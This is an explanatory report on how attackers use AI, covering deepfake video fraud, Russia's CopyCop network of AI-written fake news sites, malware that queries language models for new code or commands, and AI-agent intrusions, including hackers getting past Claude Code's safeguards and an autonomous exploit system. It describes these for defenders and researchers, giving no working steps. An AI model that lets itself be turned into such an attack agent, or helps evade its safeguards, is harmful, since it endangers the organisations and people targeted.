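Most public evidence of attackers using AI comes from threat reports, in which AI and security companies describe the malicious activity they have seen. No company sees all of it. An AI company can examine requests to its own models, and a security company attacks on its own customers. Google has an unusually broad view because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, whose staff investigate break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses data from both Gemini and Mandiant, but not from open models that criminals run on their own computers.

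Threat reports leave out attacks that nobody notices, which probably makes attackers look clumsier than they are. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. A more careful group might have escaped notice. The number of known cases can also rise because companies look harder, so it is a poor measure of how fast misuse is growing.

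### Deepfake fraud

The best-known deepfake fraud against a company happened before Insikt Group published its study. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK and invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). The money had gone out in 15 transfers by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and told CNN's Magramo that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

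The conference was a recording. The Hong Kong government said police believed the fraudsters had made it from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, and that there had been no real interaction in the meeting. The fraudsters had used much the same method that Insikt Group demonstrated seven weeks later. They also avoided the delays that made live cloning difficult, because the victim only had to watch and listen. An employee who expects instructions from senior colleagues may not find a one-way meeting strange.

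The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land gives the totals for all online crime as just over a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

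The AI figure counts complaints that mention AI, so it misses fakes that victims didn't recognise. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said the true number could be higher. Some victims may also have blamed AI for a deception that didn't involve it.

Frauds like the one against Arup can account for only a minority of the reported AI losses. Investment scams make up $632 million, leaving about $261 million for all other crimes. IC3 reports $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain payments. Even if all $261 million came from business email compromise, it would be less than 9% of that $3 billion.

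NCC Group demonstrated live voice cloning in September 2025, but neither the Arup case nor the FBI's figures establish that fraudsters now use it. The FBI's loss figures don't distinguish live voices from recorded ones. Victims rarely record phone calls, so investigators may be unable to tell how a fraudster produced the voice.

### CopyCop's fake news sites

In early March 2024, the same month it published its simulated influence operation, Insikt Group identified a large real one called CopyCop. This network of fake news sites was probably run from Russia and targeted the United States, Britain and France. Its operators used LLMs to plagiarise articles from real news outlets, translate them and give them a political slant. Recorded Future found strong ties between CopyCop and DCWeekly, the site that doubled its output after adopting AI. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in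 2016, managed DCWeekly.

Recorded Future exposed CopyCop on 9 May 2024, and over the next three days the operators registered 120 more websites. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes over 1,000 invented journalists and rewritten articles that appeared within 24 hours of the originals. As of early June, the new AI-generated articles had received little to no amplification on social media. Even in the spring, the content that had begun to gain traction was targeted and made by people.

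The CopyCop network kept growing. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 new sites that year, some in languages new to the network, including Turkish and Swahili. Most posed as fictional local newspapers, so the operators didn't have to copy a real newspaper's design. Copying a real design had taken the most human work in Insikt Group's simulation. Several supposed fact-checking sites used an off-the-shelf template and still showed its sample masthead, "The World Times".

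By 2025 the operators were very likely running their own language models, based on Meta's open Llama 3, on their own servers. They used "uncensored" versions that other people had altered to refuse fewer requests. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers. Running their own models meant that no AI company could close the operators' accounts, but the quality of their articles suffered. Some articles still contained the model's remarks about how it had rewritten the text. Recorded Future thought that removing the refusals might have made the models worse at following instructions.

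Recorded Future reported that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement across social media platforms. People probably devised most of these stories. Recorded Future attributed them to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and in some cases to Dougan. They included deepfakes, forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, so people sometimes used AI to fabricate evidence for accusations they had chosen. Sympathetic influencers then spread the stories, which makes it hard to tell how much of the engagement came from the content.

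The mass-produced articles made a new site look like a working newspaper until the operators needed it for a targeted story. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. The AI text can still be useful to the operators when few people read it, because it surrounds the targeted story with what looks like a plausible newspaper. But with so few readers, the number of articles or sites is a bad guide to influence. Other researchers, including teams at Microsoft and Clemson University, broadly confirmed who CopyCop's targets were and how its sites were connected. Engagement figures don't measure how many readers believed the stories.

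Google's 2026 findings suggest that operators are now using AI for distribution as well. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a commercial contractor that used Gemini to help build a system designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts, though it may never have run that many. Google also suspected voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign whose videos imitate real journalism, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

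### Malware that consults a language model

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described two malicious programs designed to query a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, comes close to the "self-augmenting malware" that Recorded Future had warned of. Its author designed it to request new versions of its own code from Gemini, every hour in one variant, so that antivirus software would not recognise it. But the program was still in development or testing. The author had switched off the self-updating function, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network.

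APT28, the Russian group linked to the STEELHOOK malware in Insikt Group's test, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine to steal documents and information about infected computers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls the malware LAMEHUG. It got its commands from an open model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

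Ordinary malware has stolen documents for decades using commands its authors wrote in advance. Malware that gets its commands from a model may be harder to recognise by its code, but defenders can watch for its connection to the model, and the model's host can cut that connection off. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* recommends that companies monitor their use of AI services and block any they have not approved.

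Recorded Future also proposed a five-level scale, the AI Malware Maturity Model, to help defenders judge such cases.

| Level | What attackers do with AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes | PROMPTFLUX |
| 2. Adopting | Get help with familiar work, such as phishing emails and code | A control tool that the group APT41 developed with Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Use a model during the attack, for example to generate commands | PROMPTSTEAL |
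| 4. Transforming | Let AI carry out many steps, with people still involved | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 |
| 5. Scaling | Run whole campaigns with no human oversight | None verified by late 2025 |

The scale ranks how heavily attackers rely on AI, not how much harm they do, so a conventional program that shuts down a hospital would not appear on it. Recorded Future used the scale to argue that security companies were too quick to announce "first-ever" AI attacks. The company counted four such announcements between July and November 2025. One was about PromptLock, supposedly the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper.

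Later data from another security company support this complaint. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's software detected all 12. The largest group among the others was programs written to demonstrate a technique.

The 3% figure is a share of samples, which can differ greatly from a share of attacks. One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations, but it counted the same towards the total of 405 as a researcher's demonstration that was never used outside the laboratory. Unit 42 also included conventional malware that merely used the name of an AI product to attract victims.

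The detections support Insikt Group's advice to monitor what programs do. The recipe app passed an initial file check because its digital signature made it look legitimate, but behavioural analysis and a test run in an isolated environment exposed it. However, most of the 12 samples were versions of the same ransomware, FunkSec, so they were not 12 independent tests. Unit 42 could also count only malware that somebody had already found, so both the 12 and the 405 exclude any that went unnoticed. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL and 14 months before Unit 42 published the study.

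In September 2026, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that it was safe to assume all attackers used AI in some way. Unit 42's low count is consistent with this, because an attacker can use a model to choose targets, write emails and plan a break-in without leaving any AI in the malware.

### Break-ins run by AI agents

The campaign at level 4 of Recorded Future's scale depended on this kind of use. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had got past the safeguards of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. An agent is a model that can take actions with software tools and use the results to choose its next step. The hackers used Claude Code at many stages of their attacks, and Anthropic called the campaign the first reported case of AI-orchestrated cyber espionage.

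Critics disputed how autonomous the agent had been, because people still supplied about 10% of the work at some decision points. That percentage doesn't settle the dispute, since people who do a tenth of the work may still make the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. But if the figure measures labour, the same staff could run up to ten times as many operations, a large uplift even with a person approving every important step. Anthropic later wrote that the hackers had used about as many techniques as attackers it rated a medium risk. They differed from those attackers in using an agent to coordinate the attack.

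Google's reports over the next year describe attackers handing more of the work to AI. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was still writing about productivity gains in research, deception and malware development. In May Google announced the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. In September SecurityBrief Asia reported that criminals had used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. At that point Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

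In November, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system turned newly published security fixes into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes the company as saying that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, but Google did not name a group or country.

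Accounts differ on how much of the attack was automatic. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that AI ran from end to end. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, said only that the attacker had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access. That leaves open who decided what to do once inside. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Russian comments on the server called the system a "pilot" and that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. Recorded Future's definition of level 5 also requires AI to run the later stages, so exploit_agent meets at least part of it.

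Google also wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", since attackers still rely on stolen passwords and software that its owners have not updated. Only the speed and scale have changed. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a security fix. If attackers need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 4 days, but if they need only one day, it is exposed for 13. A similar case occurred in August 2026 with PaperCut, a maker of print management software. Researchers using LLMs produced working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Riley reports that four days after disclosure, attackers who had probably also used LLMs hit hundreds of organisations.

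Speed has so far lowered quality. Google observed that automated attacks leave more traces than careful human ones, which makes them easier to detect. When the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Broken exploits can still waste defenders' time, because someone has to check which ones work.

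### Research on targets

Attackers commonly use AI for reconnaissance, though mostly with text. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a suspected Chinese group use Gemini for initial research on its targets, and a North Korean group use it to look up where cryptocurrency wallets store their data. According to Scoop, by May 2026 attackers were using LLMs to work out who reports to whom in a company, which outside firms it deals with and which employees to send phishing emails to. Such information could help fraudsters as much as hackers, since Mandiant's voice-cloning exercise relied on the same kind.

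None of these reported cases involved identifying industrial control systems from photographs, the task Insikt Group tested. This is only weak evidence that attackers aren't doing it, because someone who runs an open model on public pictures never has to contact the target or an AI company, so neither would have anything to report.
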